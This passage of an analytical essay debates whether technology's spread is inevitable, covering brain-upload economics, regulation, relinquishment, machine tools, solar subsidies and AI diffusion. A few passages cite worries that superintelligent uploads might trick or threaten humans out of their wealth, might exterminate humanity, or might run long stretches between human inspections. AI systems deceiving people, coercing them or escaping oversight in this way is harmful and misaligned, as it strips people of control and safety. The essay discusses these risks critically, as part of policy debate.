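|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 volunteers | 23 months | 23 years | 273 years |
| 10 volunteers | 30 months | 30 years | 352 years |

A limit on copying changes the growth rate. If the law let each upload make one copy a year, and everyone obeyed, the 1,000 volunteers would need 23 years instead of 23 months to reach the same number. If it allowed at most 100 uploads per volunteer, the total would stop at 100,000.

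But the law has to restrain the people who most want to break it. If 990 of the volunteers obey and the other ten secretly copy themselves at full speed, the delay is again less than seven months. A law that stops only the people who choose to obey it therefore delays the spread no more than reluctance does. To delay it longer, inspectors must slow down the offenders. If they find and shut down 40% of the hidden copies each month, the hidden population grows by 20% a month, and ten volunteers need more than nine years to reach 8 billion. If they shut down half, it doesn't grow.

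The example makes generous assumptions about hardware and demand. In the final month, factories have to supply computers for another 4 billion minds, and there has to be enough paid work for all of them. Hanson's one-month doubling time is for the whole em economy rather than the number of copies, though the two might rise together. He bases it partly on how quickly today's factories can produce their own mass in machines, and partly on how much growth sped up when farming replaced foraging and when industry replaced farming.

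The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, called this figure the "single craziest claim" in the book. Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to natural resources, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the world economy's annual growth rate. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that similar obstacles must have stood in the way of farming and industry, and that people eventually overcame them. He added that a city or nation that overcame the obstacles to ems might quickly dominate the world.

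Hanson shows in his reply that fast growth is possible, but he gives little reason to expect a doubling every month. The selection argument depends heavily on the growth rate. If the number of uploads could grow no faster than about 6% a year, twice the world economy's present rate, a shortage of volunteers would delay the result by about 79 years, so public reluctance would matter.

### Bans, delays and taxes

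Hanson's forecast also depends on nobody forcibly preventing the copying. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Econlib reprints, he says he is working out what is likely to happen "if no special effort is made to avoid it". He assumes that social systems will mostly fail to prevent ems from taking over the economy. The selection argument therefore shows that reluctance alone might not stop uploading, but not that a ban would fail.

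In 1994, Hanson expected voters to react strongly against competition from "machine-people", and thought governments might forbid uploading or severely restrict copying. But he argued that without a world government or strong treaties, some country would eventually develop uploads anyway, so a ban elsewhere would only delay them. Even under a world government, people might upload and copy themselves in secret, perhaps using cryptography to hide it.

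He also thought that delay would make the change more sudden and more unequal. Computers would keep improving while politicians held uploading back, so the first uploads would be cheaper to copy and could run faster. They might gain years of experience before anyone could catch up, and billions of copies of the first few dozen people might then take almost all the jobs. A sudden change would also be more likely to cause military and social instability. Hanson concluded that people should, if anything, speed the research up.

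This is an argument against delaying the first upload. It is a much weaker argument against slowing the copying afterwards, because limiting copying makes the change more gradual. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society does best to adopt a potentially harmful new technology gradually. In their model, if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Someone could accept both arguments, and so hurry the research but restrict the copying. But if the restriction collapsed years later, when computers were cheap and plentiful, the collapse could cause the sudden change that Hanson feared.

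Hanson preferred taxing uploads to forbidding them. He thought uploading would increase total wealth, so people who owned shares or property could gain more from their investments than they lost in wages. If voters demanded action, politicians could tax uploads and copies and give the money to those who would otherwise lose. The tax would slow the growth of wealth, but wealth would still grow faster than it would without uploads. He admitted that if each copy were counted separately, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. He also advised against taxing uploads especially heavily or treating them as property, because segregated groups are more likely to rebel.

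The bioethicist James Hughes called this future a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a 2004 book, and he and Hanson argued about it by email in 2006. Their exchange appeared as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007). Hughes wanted redistribution from rich to poor, a guaranteed basic income and limits on how many copies uploads could make. He argued that only people who already exist have rights, so preventing a copy wrongs nobody. Hanson thought creating someone whose life is worth living is good, and he counted the lives such limits would prevent as a loss.

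Hanson also asked whom Hughes meant by the poor. A million copies of one person may each earn very little, but together they may be rich. Humans would have much more money per head than uploads but would also need much more to live on. Hughes had no settled answer, and suggested that a future legislature might need two chambers, one for personalities and one for bodies.

They came closer to agreement on enforcement. Hughes broke the speed limit every day on his way to work in Connecticut but had received only two tickets in ten years, because catching every speeder would take far too many police officers. He expected surveillance to become cheaper, so that automatic tracking would make full enforcement affordable and voters could decide whether they wanted it.

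In reply, Hanson imagined an upload called John Smith who needs 10,000 workers. Running an upload costs $1 a year, but the law sets a minimum wage of $100. Obeying the law would cost Smith $1 million a year. He could instead make 10,000 secret copies of himself for $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would be unlikely to report him. To stop him, officials might have to inspect every computer that could run an upload efficiently. They would have to do this worldwide, because any "free wage zone" would defeat the rule. Hughes agreed that this would require global governance.

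A tax of $99 per upload would tempt Smith just as much as the minimum wage does. So Hanson's preferred policy is easier to enforce than a strict limit only if the tax is small.

Hughes thought that if most people believed Hanson's forecast, they would work hard to get uploading banned. A credible promise to share the gains, such as the basic income Hughes supported, would give them less reason to. His proposal might therefore do more to bring about Hanson's future than anything in Hanson's 1994 essay, even though Hughes attacked that future.

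### Who would control the copies

Hanson's lawyer decides for herself whether to make copies, but Caplan thinks other people would decide for her. He asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics who serve without complaint.

Caplan later argued that most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would choose which brains to copy and what situation the copies woke up in. An employer could create a few dozen copies, threaten them with death to find out how well they could work, and then punish any later copy that did worse. Caplan concluded that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves. He doesn't believe they would be conscious, so he considers this a very good outcome for humans.

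Hanson had already argued in *The Future of Slavery* that threats of pain can make people pick cotton or row a galley, but work badly in complex jobs that need initiative and creativity. He also argued that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first ems would be successful people who had volunteered to be scanned in a world that forbids slavery. They would not have volunteered if they expected to become slaves. The only alternative to volunteering, he wrote in *Caplan Debate Status*, is that someone killed them against their will.

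Hanson's historical evidence is weaker. He wrote that slaves were about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the US South. The economist Bradley Hansen, in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), objected that some statements in Hanson's literature review were "simply wrong". The figure for the South is wrong, since the 1860 census counted nearly 4 million slaves among the roughly 12 million people in the slave states.

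The point about volunteers is better, but Hanson's own selection argument undermines it. If copies of one willing lawyer can fill a trade, so can copies of one enslaved lawyer. Hanson concedes that where the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive em "could fill a whole slave sector". In 1994 he had warned that if pirates stole one copy of an upload, they might torture millions of copies into working. Only law or secure computers could prevent this, however careful most volunteers were.

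If Caplan is right, uploading would spread even more easily, because nobody would need the lawyer's consent after the first copy. But human owners would be in charge, and governments have long experience of regulating property and profits. The owners' control might not last. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, noted how long ems would work between daily inspections by a human owner. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience nearly three years between inspections.

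### Whether to allow uploading at all

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute accepts that uploads could take over the economy but questions whether people should create them. In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (2017), he reviews Hanson's book and calls its proposal to subsidise the technology "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous". He expects that uploads much smarter than humans would trick or threaten humans into giving up their wealth. In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, Baum adds that uploads might not be conscious, so if they replaced humanity, there might be nobody left to experience anything.

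Hanson replied in *Baum on Age of Em* that clever people have not usually taken everything from the less clever, and that retirees keep great wealth although they are weaker than younger people. He also wrote that he had tried not to take much of a position on whether the em world would be good overall, but this is hard to reconcile with his book's recommendation to speed up research on modelling brain cells. He does not think the danger is negligible, either. After a 2016 debate, he commented under Caplan's (2016) account of it that he had meant to put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at 30% "at most".

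Baum considers whether to hold back neuroscience and brain imaging until people better understand whether uploading is a good idea. Stopping uploading at this stage would avoid the problem of hidden copies, because there is nothing to copy before the first upload. But neuroscience also advances medicine, and imaging technology helps find landmines. Baum thinks the benefits probably outweigh the risks for now, although some lines of research may eventually need restrictions.

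Hanson's book suggests another drawback of slowing brain research while computers keep improving. Uploading needs cheap computers, good scans and good models of brain cells. If computers are the last of these to be ready, Hanson expects a broad transition that people see coming. If scans or cell models are last, he expects a narrow one, and slowing brain research would make that more likely.

### If AI comes first

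In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected uploads, or "ems", to arrive when AI was less than halfway to human-level abilities, which would leave a long period of high demand for em labour. He had informally asked AI experts how far their fields had come towards human abilities in twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way, from which he inferred that the rest would take centuries. Scott Alexander objected in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* that Hanson had set aside surveys in which AI researchers gave much earlier dates, but had relied on a few enthusiastic futurists for his estimate that uploading was about a century away.

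Alexander's doubts now look justified. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and Anthropic's model has found its 3-SAT algorithm without human help. Nobody has emulated even a mouse brain. AI can't yet do every job, but it would take a remarkable reversal for uploads to do that first.

This removes most of the economic force from Hanson's argument about uploads. His lawyer can pay for copies because clients need human-level work and can't get it more cheaply elsewhere. If an AI agent can draft the contract for less, nobody will lend her the money. PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds* reports a similar conclusion from one analysis, that emulations would need too much computing power to compete with purpose-built AI, though the article is a machine-written summary and so a weak source.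 Some people might still want to be uploaded in the hope of outliving their bodies, but they would have to use their savings or persuade someone else to pay. Uploading would then spread only as far as people wanted it for its own sake, and it could remain rare if most didn't.

The copying part of the argument applies even more directly to AI than to uploads. A company can run a million copies of an agent without finding anyone willing to have their brain scanned. But it still needs computers and customers, and governments can still restrict what it does.

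But an AI agent runs because somebody pays to run it, not because it finds life worth living and takes out a loan. The willing few are therefore companies and their customers, who will choose the agents that are most useful to them. This is closer to Caplan's picture than to Hanson's. AI agents are also less like people than ems would be. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said that if ems were much better than humans at any job, they would probably be better at almost every job, because the two are so similar. He said it is more plausible that humans and machines will each be better at many jobs when they are very different from each other. AI might therefore replace workers more unevenly than ems would.

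The pressure that drives down the lawyer's wage could also affect employers who want to keep their staff. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic writes that the economic transition "is not predetermined" and that companies can choose to retrain workers instead of cutting jobs. It adds that voluntary action can't replace a government response that holds all companies to the same standard. An employer who pays for retraining may lose business to one who doesn't, just as an upload who holds out for a better wage loses clients to one who accepts less.

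## The case that society shapes which technologies spread

Employers, uploads and AI companies all compete under rules that people made and can change. An employer who pays for retraining, for example, loses business only if rivals are free not to pay for it. Writers who think society decides which technologies spread start from those rules, and from the customers, protesters and institutions that can obstruct a technology. Their best-known clash with the other side began in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published a warning in *Wired*.

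### Whether to give technologies up

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) because their products might copy themselves. An engineered virus or a tiny machine could multiply, while a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and protected information, but Joy thought knowledge alone would be enough to use the new technologies, so one malicious person might be able to do what had once taken a state. He expected computers to be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030.

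Joy considered building defensive shields and leaving the Earth, and rejected both. He saw only one realistic alternative, "relinquishment", which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the US decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by an international treaty in 1972. Inspectors would have to check companies as well as government laboratories, and scientists would need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath. Joy admitted that these inspections would be harder than monitoring nuclear weapons, because the same research could have both commercial and military uses. His model was also less encouraging than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for almost two decades.

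The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that people should give up much less than Joy proposed. He thought abandoning whole fields would take a totalitarian government, deny sick people treatments, and drive the research underground, where the least responsible people would continue it. But he accepted narrow limits, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

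In 2005 Joy and Kurzweil jointly criticised the US government in the *New York Times* for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Joy had wanted to restrict whole areas of knowledge and Kurzweil only particular dangers, but a recipe for a deadly virus was specific enough for Kurzweil to oppose publishing it too.

### Tunnel vision and co-evolution

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, answered Joy within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) argued that enthusiasts and pessimists both have tunnel vision. Both groups look at a technology on its own and assume it will continue on its present path. They leave out the courts, markets, regulators and protesters that might divert it, and they treat every step after the first as easy. Brown and Duguid thought this explained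 why people had once expected nuclear power plants in every home.

Brown and Duguid (2001) expanded their reply a year later in *Don't Count Society Out*, which took the intermediate position known as "co-evolution". In this view, a new product changes what people do, and people respond with lawsuits, boycotts, purchases and new habits, which affect what companies develop next. For example, protests over genetically modified crops led Monsanto to suspend its research on sterile seeds.

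Joy had written that humanity was heading into the new century with "no brakes". Brown and Duguid replied that institutions serve as brakes. Committees, agencies and professional bodies slow innovation down, which is useful when speed is part of the danger, though people often complain about it. Where the old institutions are inadequate, people can create new ones, as Americans did in the early twentieth century after cars, telephones and mass migration transformed their cities.

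They also answered Joy's fear of self-replication, arguing that nothing copies itself without a suitable environment and that people can change the environment. Handwashing and sanitary codes limit the spread of germs that nobody can eliminate, and computer users can disconnect from a network that is spreading a virus.

Brown and Duguid's use of Thomas Malthus is less convincing. Malthus predicted in 1798 that population would outrun the food supply. In their first reply, they called this a "self-unfulfilling" prophecy, meaning that the warning helped society prevent what it predicted. But in the longer version they attribute the failure of his prediction to rising farm productivity and smaller families in industrial cities, neither of which was a response to Malthus. They add that his forecast helped justify the harsh Poor Laws, so a warning can also lead to a bad response.

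### Machines that learned to talk

Events since 2001 have supported Brown and Duguid on nanotechnology. Joy thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years. Brown and Duguid pointed out that nobody had a detailed route from computer simulations to working devices, and nobody has yet built an assembler of the kind Joy feared. Genetically modified crops are a more mixed case, since farmers in the Americas went on to plant them widely.

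Brown and Duguid were wrong about AI. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the learning abilities, linguistic competence or common sense of a five-year-old. They cited a conference in 2000 where robotics experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings zero on a scale of zero to five. Language models now converse fluently on almost any subject, and an AI model has found a new algorithm for 3-SAT without human help. Joy's prediction of an intelligent robot by 2030 now looks much more reasonable than it did to his critics.

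Part of the social argument depended on this technical forecast. Brown and Duguid expected software to complement people because it was good at sorting data and bad at judgement. That reason is weak now that software can do much of the work that calls for judgement. They also believed that the remaining steps were hard, which would give institutions plenty of time to react. Institutions may still be able to react, but they may have to do so sooner.

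The spread of AI still depends on its environment. An AI program can't copy itself without chips, electricity and someone's data centre, and governments can inspect all of these.

Brown and Duguid also listed what artificial creatures would have to do before they threatened society, including entering a debate, taking a class, joining a union and passing a law. AI can already do the first two. Joining a union and passing a law also require permission. A model can draft a bill, but the bill becomes law only if a legislature votes for it, and legislatures decide who may vote. Better AI does not by itself remove this control, although legislators could come to approve whatever the model drafts.

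### Who chose the machine tool

Brown and Duguid mostly describe how people react to technologies that already exist. The historian David Noble looked for choices made earlier, while engineers were still designing them. His example, in *Forces of Production* (1984), was the automation of machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal into parts.

In the 1940s skilled machinists controlled cutting machines by hand. Engineers developed two ways to automate the work. In record-playback, a machinist made the first part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then repeated them from the tape. In numerical control, an engineer or programmer in an office described the part in numbers, and a punched tape carried the instructions to the machine. Record-playback depended on the machinist's skill, while numerical control moved much of the planning into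 the office.

Noble argued that technical merits do not fully explain why numerical control won. The US Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts and began paying for the technology in 1949. An MIT laboratory demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952. When manufacturers showed little interest, the Air Force paid for more than a hundred machines and installed them in its contractors' factories. It also backed a programming language that needed large computers, which small workshops could not afford.

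Noble also found engineers and executives who welcomed the system as a chance to take control of production away from machinists, at a time of bitter labour disputes. But they still needed machinists, because tapes contained errors and tools wore down. From 1968 General Electric experimented with giving workers at its plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, more responsibility for their numerically controlled machines. According to Noble, managers ended the experiment in the 1970s because it threatened their authority.

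Noble's critics can reply that record-playback was worse at what the Air Force needed. If a part is too complicated for anyone to cut accurately by hand, there is no accurate cut to record. This reply is strong for aircraft wings but weaker for the many simpler parts that ordinary workshops made. Later history also fits Noble's view that the machines could have been designed differently. By the 1980s, cheap microprocessors let machinists program the machines on the shop floor, and Japanese manufacturers sold large numbers of simpler machines to small American firms.

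Even so, computers now control machine tools all over the world, as a determinist would expect. But money and authority influenced who wrote the programs and which firms could afford the machines. That counts against the strong claim that both automation and its design were inevitable, but not against the weaker claim that someone would automate metal cutting.

Noble's story also complicates the phrase "society shapes technology", because the Air Force and the managers made the choices while the machinists had little say. Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex similarly argue that power over technology choices today is concentrated among people who find it convenient for technology to look inevitable, according to the university's *Sussex academics challenge tech-driven futures in a UNESCO think-piece* (2026). Someone can therefore reject determinism and still expect to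 have no influence over AI.

### Prophets of inevitability

The political theorist Langdon Winner thought that people give up some of their influence over technology when they believe forecasts that its course is inevitable. In *Prophets of Inevitability* (MIT Technology Review, 1998), he complained that popular writers described technology as a "tectonic force" or a set of laws, while historians who studied particular technologies found engineers, planners and interest groups making decisions. He thought such talk earned forecasters lecture fees and book contracts, and comforted readers with a future that somebody had already worked out. He worried that people who should be deciding how to use technology in schools, clinics and workplaces would see no point in trying.

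Winner's example of a hidden choice is the household refrigerator, which runs on an electric motor instead of burning gas. He attributes this to the influence of the electric power industry. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan had told the story in more detail in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Gas refrigerators were silent and had few moving parts to break, but General Electric and other large companies could spend far more on developing and advertising electric ones. Like Noble's machine tools, the example concerns which form of a technology spread. Households in rich countries were probably going to get refrigerators of one kind or another, so Winner goes too far in concluding that "nothing is historically necessary".

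Winner also criticised a *Forbes* report on electronic tracking, which warned of a surveillance state and then concluded, "Let the chips fall where they may." He thought the obvious response was new legislation. The European Union later passed the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, and the Irish regulator used it to fine Meta €1.2 billion in 2023. *Forbes* was right that the technology would spread, since companies still track people on an enormous scale, but it was wrong to assume that nobody could impose conditions on it.

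### Early and late control

These cases don't show when people can best intervene. Collingridge's dilemma is that people know too little about a technology early on to control it well, and later depend on it too much to change it easily. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised people to prefer technologies that make mistakes easy to discover and correct, and to avoid depending on any single one.

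Leaded petrol shows how much harm late control can allow. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, and by 1925 public health experts were warning that it could poison people. The United States began to phase it out only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Ignorance was only part of the problem, because companies could sell leaded petrol without proving it safe, while opponents could not yet prove the harm. The world did eventually give it up, though this took nearly a century and happened after refiners had other ways to make suitable fuel.

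The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" to explain why mature technologies are so hard to redirect. As a large system grows, it gains factories, trained staff, investors, and organisations whose survival depends on it. One of his cases was the German chemical company BASF, which learned before the First World War to make ammonia under high pressure. Wartime demand for explosives paid for huge plants and many specialists. After the war, the company looked for other uses for the specialists' skills, and they went on to make methanol and then petrol from coal. The petrol cost too much to compete with cheap oil. In 1933 the company's successor, IG Farben, accepted a guaranteed price from the Nazi government, which wanted its own fuel supply.

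Nobody had planned this sequence when BASF built its first ammonia plant. Hughes did not think it was inevitable either, because momentum comes from people and money, and a large enough shock can change its direction. In his view, social construction describes young systems best, and determinism seems more plausible for old ones. If he is right, AI will become harder to redirect as more companies, careers and investments come to depend on it replacing workers.

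### How solar power became cheap

One response to Collingridge and Hughes is to build momentum behind better technologies. Bostrom proposed this idea, called differential technological development, in 2002 as an alternative to trying to stop technology altogether.

Drago considers renewable energy one of the best examples of society shaping which technologies spread. Fossil fuels long had no good substitute, which made them hard to restrain under Barnett and colleagues' rule. But governments and investors paid to develop renewable energy before it could compete with fossil fuels.

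Solar panels show how this works. According to Max Roser's *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* (Our World in Data, 2020), panels cost about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, after adjusting for inflation. Over the same period, the total capacity ever installed grew from less than a megawatt to nearly 600 gigawatts. Each time that total doubled, the price fell by about 20% on average.

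Subsidies paid for much of the early growth of solar power. Satellite builders were among the first customers, because a panel in orbit was worth almost any price. Japan later subsidised panels on houses. In 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of new panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, more than three times what households then paid for electricity. German customers paid for this through a renewable energy surcharge on their bills, which reached almost 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017. Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply the market Germany had created, and panel prices fell for everyone.

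As a simplified example, suppose a new technology costs $5 per watt after the first gigawatt, its established rival costs $1, and a government pays the difference on every watt until the new technology is as cheap. The total cost of such a policy depends on how much the price falls with each doubling of cumulative production.

| Fall in price per doubling | Total capacity when prices match | Total subsidy |
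|---|---|---|
| 20% | 148 gigawatts | $64 billion |
| 15% | about 960 gigawatts | $290 billion |
| 10% | about 40,000 gigawatts | $7 trillion |

Making the new technology competitive costs about a hundred times as much if it improves half as fast. Governments that subsidised solar power backed a product that happened to get cheaper unusually quickly, and they would have wasted most of the money on one that didn't.

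The calculation also assumes that growing output causes the falling price, but the fact that both happened together for decades doesn't prove this. In a 2018 paper, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik found that public and private research mattered most between 1980 and 2012, and that the savings from larger factories became more important after 2001. The researchers concluded that policies to expand the market had played a key part, since larger markets also encouraged companies to do research.

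Drago overstates the result by putting renewables at close to half of electricity production. The energy think tank Ember put the worldwide share at about 32% in 2024, much of it from hydroelectric dams, an older technology. Coal use also reached a record that year. Governments have made a clean source of energy cheap much sooner than it would otherwise have been, but they have not yet made the world give up the dirty ones. Bell Laboratories had made a practical solar cell in 1954. Policy made solar cells affordable to ordinary customers sooner, but it did not reverse the order of any inventions.

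### Assisting workers instead of replacing them

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson want governments to influence the direction of AI in a similar way. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they reject the idea that better technology automatically raises wages. A machine that only takes over a worker's tasks can make its owner richer without making anyone else more productive. Wages are more likely to rise when technology helps workers do their jobs better or creates new tasks for them. They think companies have put too much effort into replacing workers, and propose subsidies for technology that complements them.

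They also point out that US taxes already favour machines. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the US taxed labour at an effective rate of more than 25%, but equipment and software at only about 5%. Suppose a worker costs $100 before tax and a machine that does the same job costs $110. With taxes of 25% and 5%, the worker costs $125 and the machine $115.50, so the company buys the machine even though it uses more resources. Equal taxes would remove this incentive without banning anything.

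In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) extend the complaint to research. They think too many researchers are trying to build systems that work alone, though they do not oppose all automation. They blame economic incentives and the culture of computer science, where many people assume that AI has an inner logic that leads to automation.

A subsidy for AI that assists workers could speed up the development of AI that replaces them, which it was meant to hold back, because a model that gets better at helping a lawyer usually gets better at replacing one too. Solar subsidies do not have this problem, since better solar panels do not improve coal plants.

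This problem would be smaller if assistants and replacements needed different abilities. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks they do. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) explains that an agent with 70% accuracy might do the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A company could safely automate some work with the first agent but not with the second. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Someone who wants help writing a story may even prefer an unpredictable assistant. Narayanan therefore suggests training assistants and replacements differently, which would let a government subsidise one without the other.

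But companies that sell automation have a strong incentive to make it more reliable, and if they succeed the gap will close. A subsidy for assistants might then do little more than delay widespread automation by some years. Drago thinks those years matter a great deal, because people will pay for tools that keep them employable only while they still earn wages. The market for assistants is therefore strongest before automation becomes widespread.

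Radiology is the favourite example of AI that assists people. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton's forecast was wrong, but this does little to settle the dispute about the longer term, because Barnett and colleagues also expect AI to assist people while its abilities are limited. The test will come when AI can do a job just as well alone and more cheaply.

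For some years after computers began beating world chess champions, a person working with a computer could beat a computer playing alone. Programs then improved until the human partner added little or nothing. Most jobs are far less clearly defined than chess, and someone has to answer for the results. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that people with tools will always outperform machines working alone.

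### AI as normal technology

The most developed current version of the social argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their argument avoids the weakness in Brown and Duguid's case because it doesn't depend on AI remaining unintelligent. They write that it holds however much progress in AI methods speeds up.

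Narayanan and Kapoor separate the steps a technology takes from the laboratory to the economy. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products. Individuals and firms decide to use the products, and then organisations, laws and habits change to make the most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think the last step takes decades. When factories first got electricity, owners replaced steam engines with electric motors and gained little. The large gains came only after they had rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they trained and hired workers, nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station.

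AI spreads even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators and customers to keep demanding proof before they trust AI with decisions like these.

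They also warn against measuring adoption by how many people use a technology rather than how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. People use AI much more now, so these figures are out of date, but the distinction is still useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since become more cautious about the future. In 2025 they called the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and rejected scenarios of very rapid takeoff. In July 2026 Narayanan said that their framework is right "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, which he said self-improving AI could cause. He took that possibility seriously, but argued that no event inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. For example, a brilliant machine would still need clinical trials to develop a medicine, and those often take 10 to 15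 years. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will study subjects including how quickly AI spreads, what holds it back, and the prospect of self-improving AI.

Narayanan also said in July that language models seemed nowhere near the great leaps of human scientific creativity. The 3-SAT result three months later makes that claim harder to defend. The result fits better with another of his claims, that AI is strongest where a computer or an expert can check the answer, as with a proof.

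*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the website LessWrong, makes the more basic objection that even if the effects of AI arrive gradually at first, AI may not keep behaving like earlier technologies. This is correct, because an AI system may be able to advise a company on how to reorganise around AI, whereas factory owners had to work out for themselves how to use electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence that people changed their organisations slowly in the past, but none about organisations that have such help.

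The slow spread of a technology also doesn't show that society chose it. The factories took 40 years to benefit from electricity, and then nearly all of them used it. If AI follows the same path, people will have decades to write laws and redesign jobs, but the delay alone won't make them do it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use the time to make society more resilient. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they prefer this to exceptional measures such as restricting which models companies can release. Their view is much closer to Brown and Duguid's than to Joy's.

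Narayanan considers a future in which AI systems own and run companies, and hire and fire people, to be dystopian even if the systems have good values. He thinks preventing it will take policy and politics. Banning software from owning companies would not be enough, because a human owner could sign whatever the software decided. The law would also have to require people to make some decisions themselves, even when software would make them faster and more cheaply.

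## The case that people can refuse a valuable technology

A law that reserved some decisions for people would give up some of the economic gains that automation could bring. Several writers think societies can make such sacrifices because they have often done so before. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and a good deal of medical research. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

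Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". Even when nobody objects to an invention, small obstacles can hold it up. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial diseases were killing roughly 300,000 Americans a year. The delay is good evidence that a valuable idea can go unused for a decade, but weaker evidence that people can refuse one on purpose.

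Garrison Lovely applies the argument to AI that could replace human workers. Lovely has written that technology comes from deliberate choices made under powerful pressures, and that people have changed those pressures before. Lovely's book *Obsolete*, according to its subtitle, explains how to stop the AI industry's "race to replace us". Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) says the book treats human obsolescence as a problem of political economy. If that view is right, refusing the technology requires political power as well as good arguments.

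Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has examined the historical claim more closely. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a series of case studies for the group, Jeffrey Heninger looked for people or organisations that could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up because it might harm others. He studied solar geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists other candidates that nobody in the project has investigated, such as airships, nanotechnology and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

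### Maas's collection

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has gathered a much longer list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Maas counted about 160 candidate cases but said many of them needed much more analysis. Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes about twenty of them and groups those that arrived late by the apparent reason for the delay.

| Reason for the delay | Maas's example |
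|---|---|
| Nobody noticed an easy improvement | Weavers worked for 5,000 years before the flying shuttle of 1733 |
| Uncertainty about the law | For centuries the English neglected mechanised sawmills, wrongly believing that Parliament had outlawed them |
| Local tastes | American drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine than electric ones |
| Government policy | Japan's Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms for 250 years |
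| Rivalry between officials | Infighting held up early Soviet work on long-range missiles |
| Earlier technical choices | Funding and hardware suited other kinds of AI, which may have delayed neural networks by decades |

The other examples are projects that people considered and dropped. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, a national computer network that might have become an early internet. France gave up its hovertrains, and the United States gave up nuclear-powered aircraft. In the early 1990s the US defence research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think".

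Many of these are not examples of restraint. The weavers did not refuse the flying shuttle, because nobody had thought of it yet. The United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit in 1963 to reflect radio signals, but it had little reason to continue once communications satellites could do the job better. The Japanese case is weaker than it looks, because villagers kept many guns for hunting and for scaring animals off their crops. Maas accepts that some projects ended because they looked unworkable, expensive or redundant, and finds genuine concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only "a few cases".

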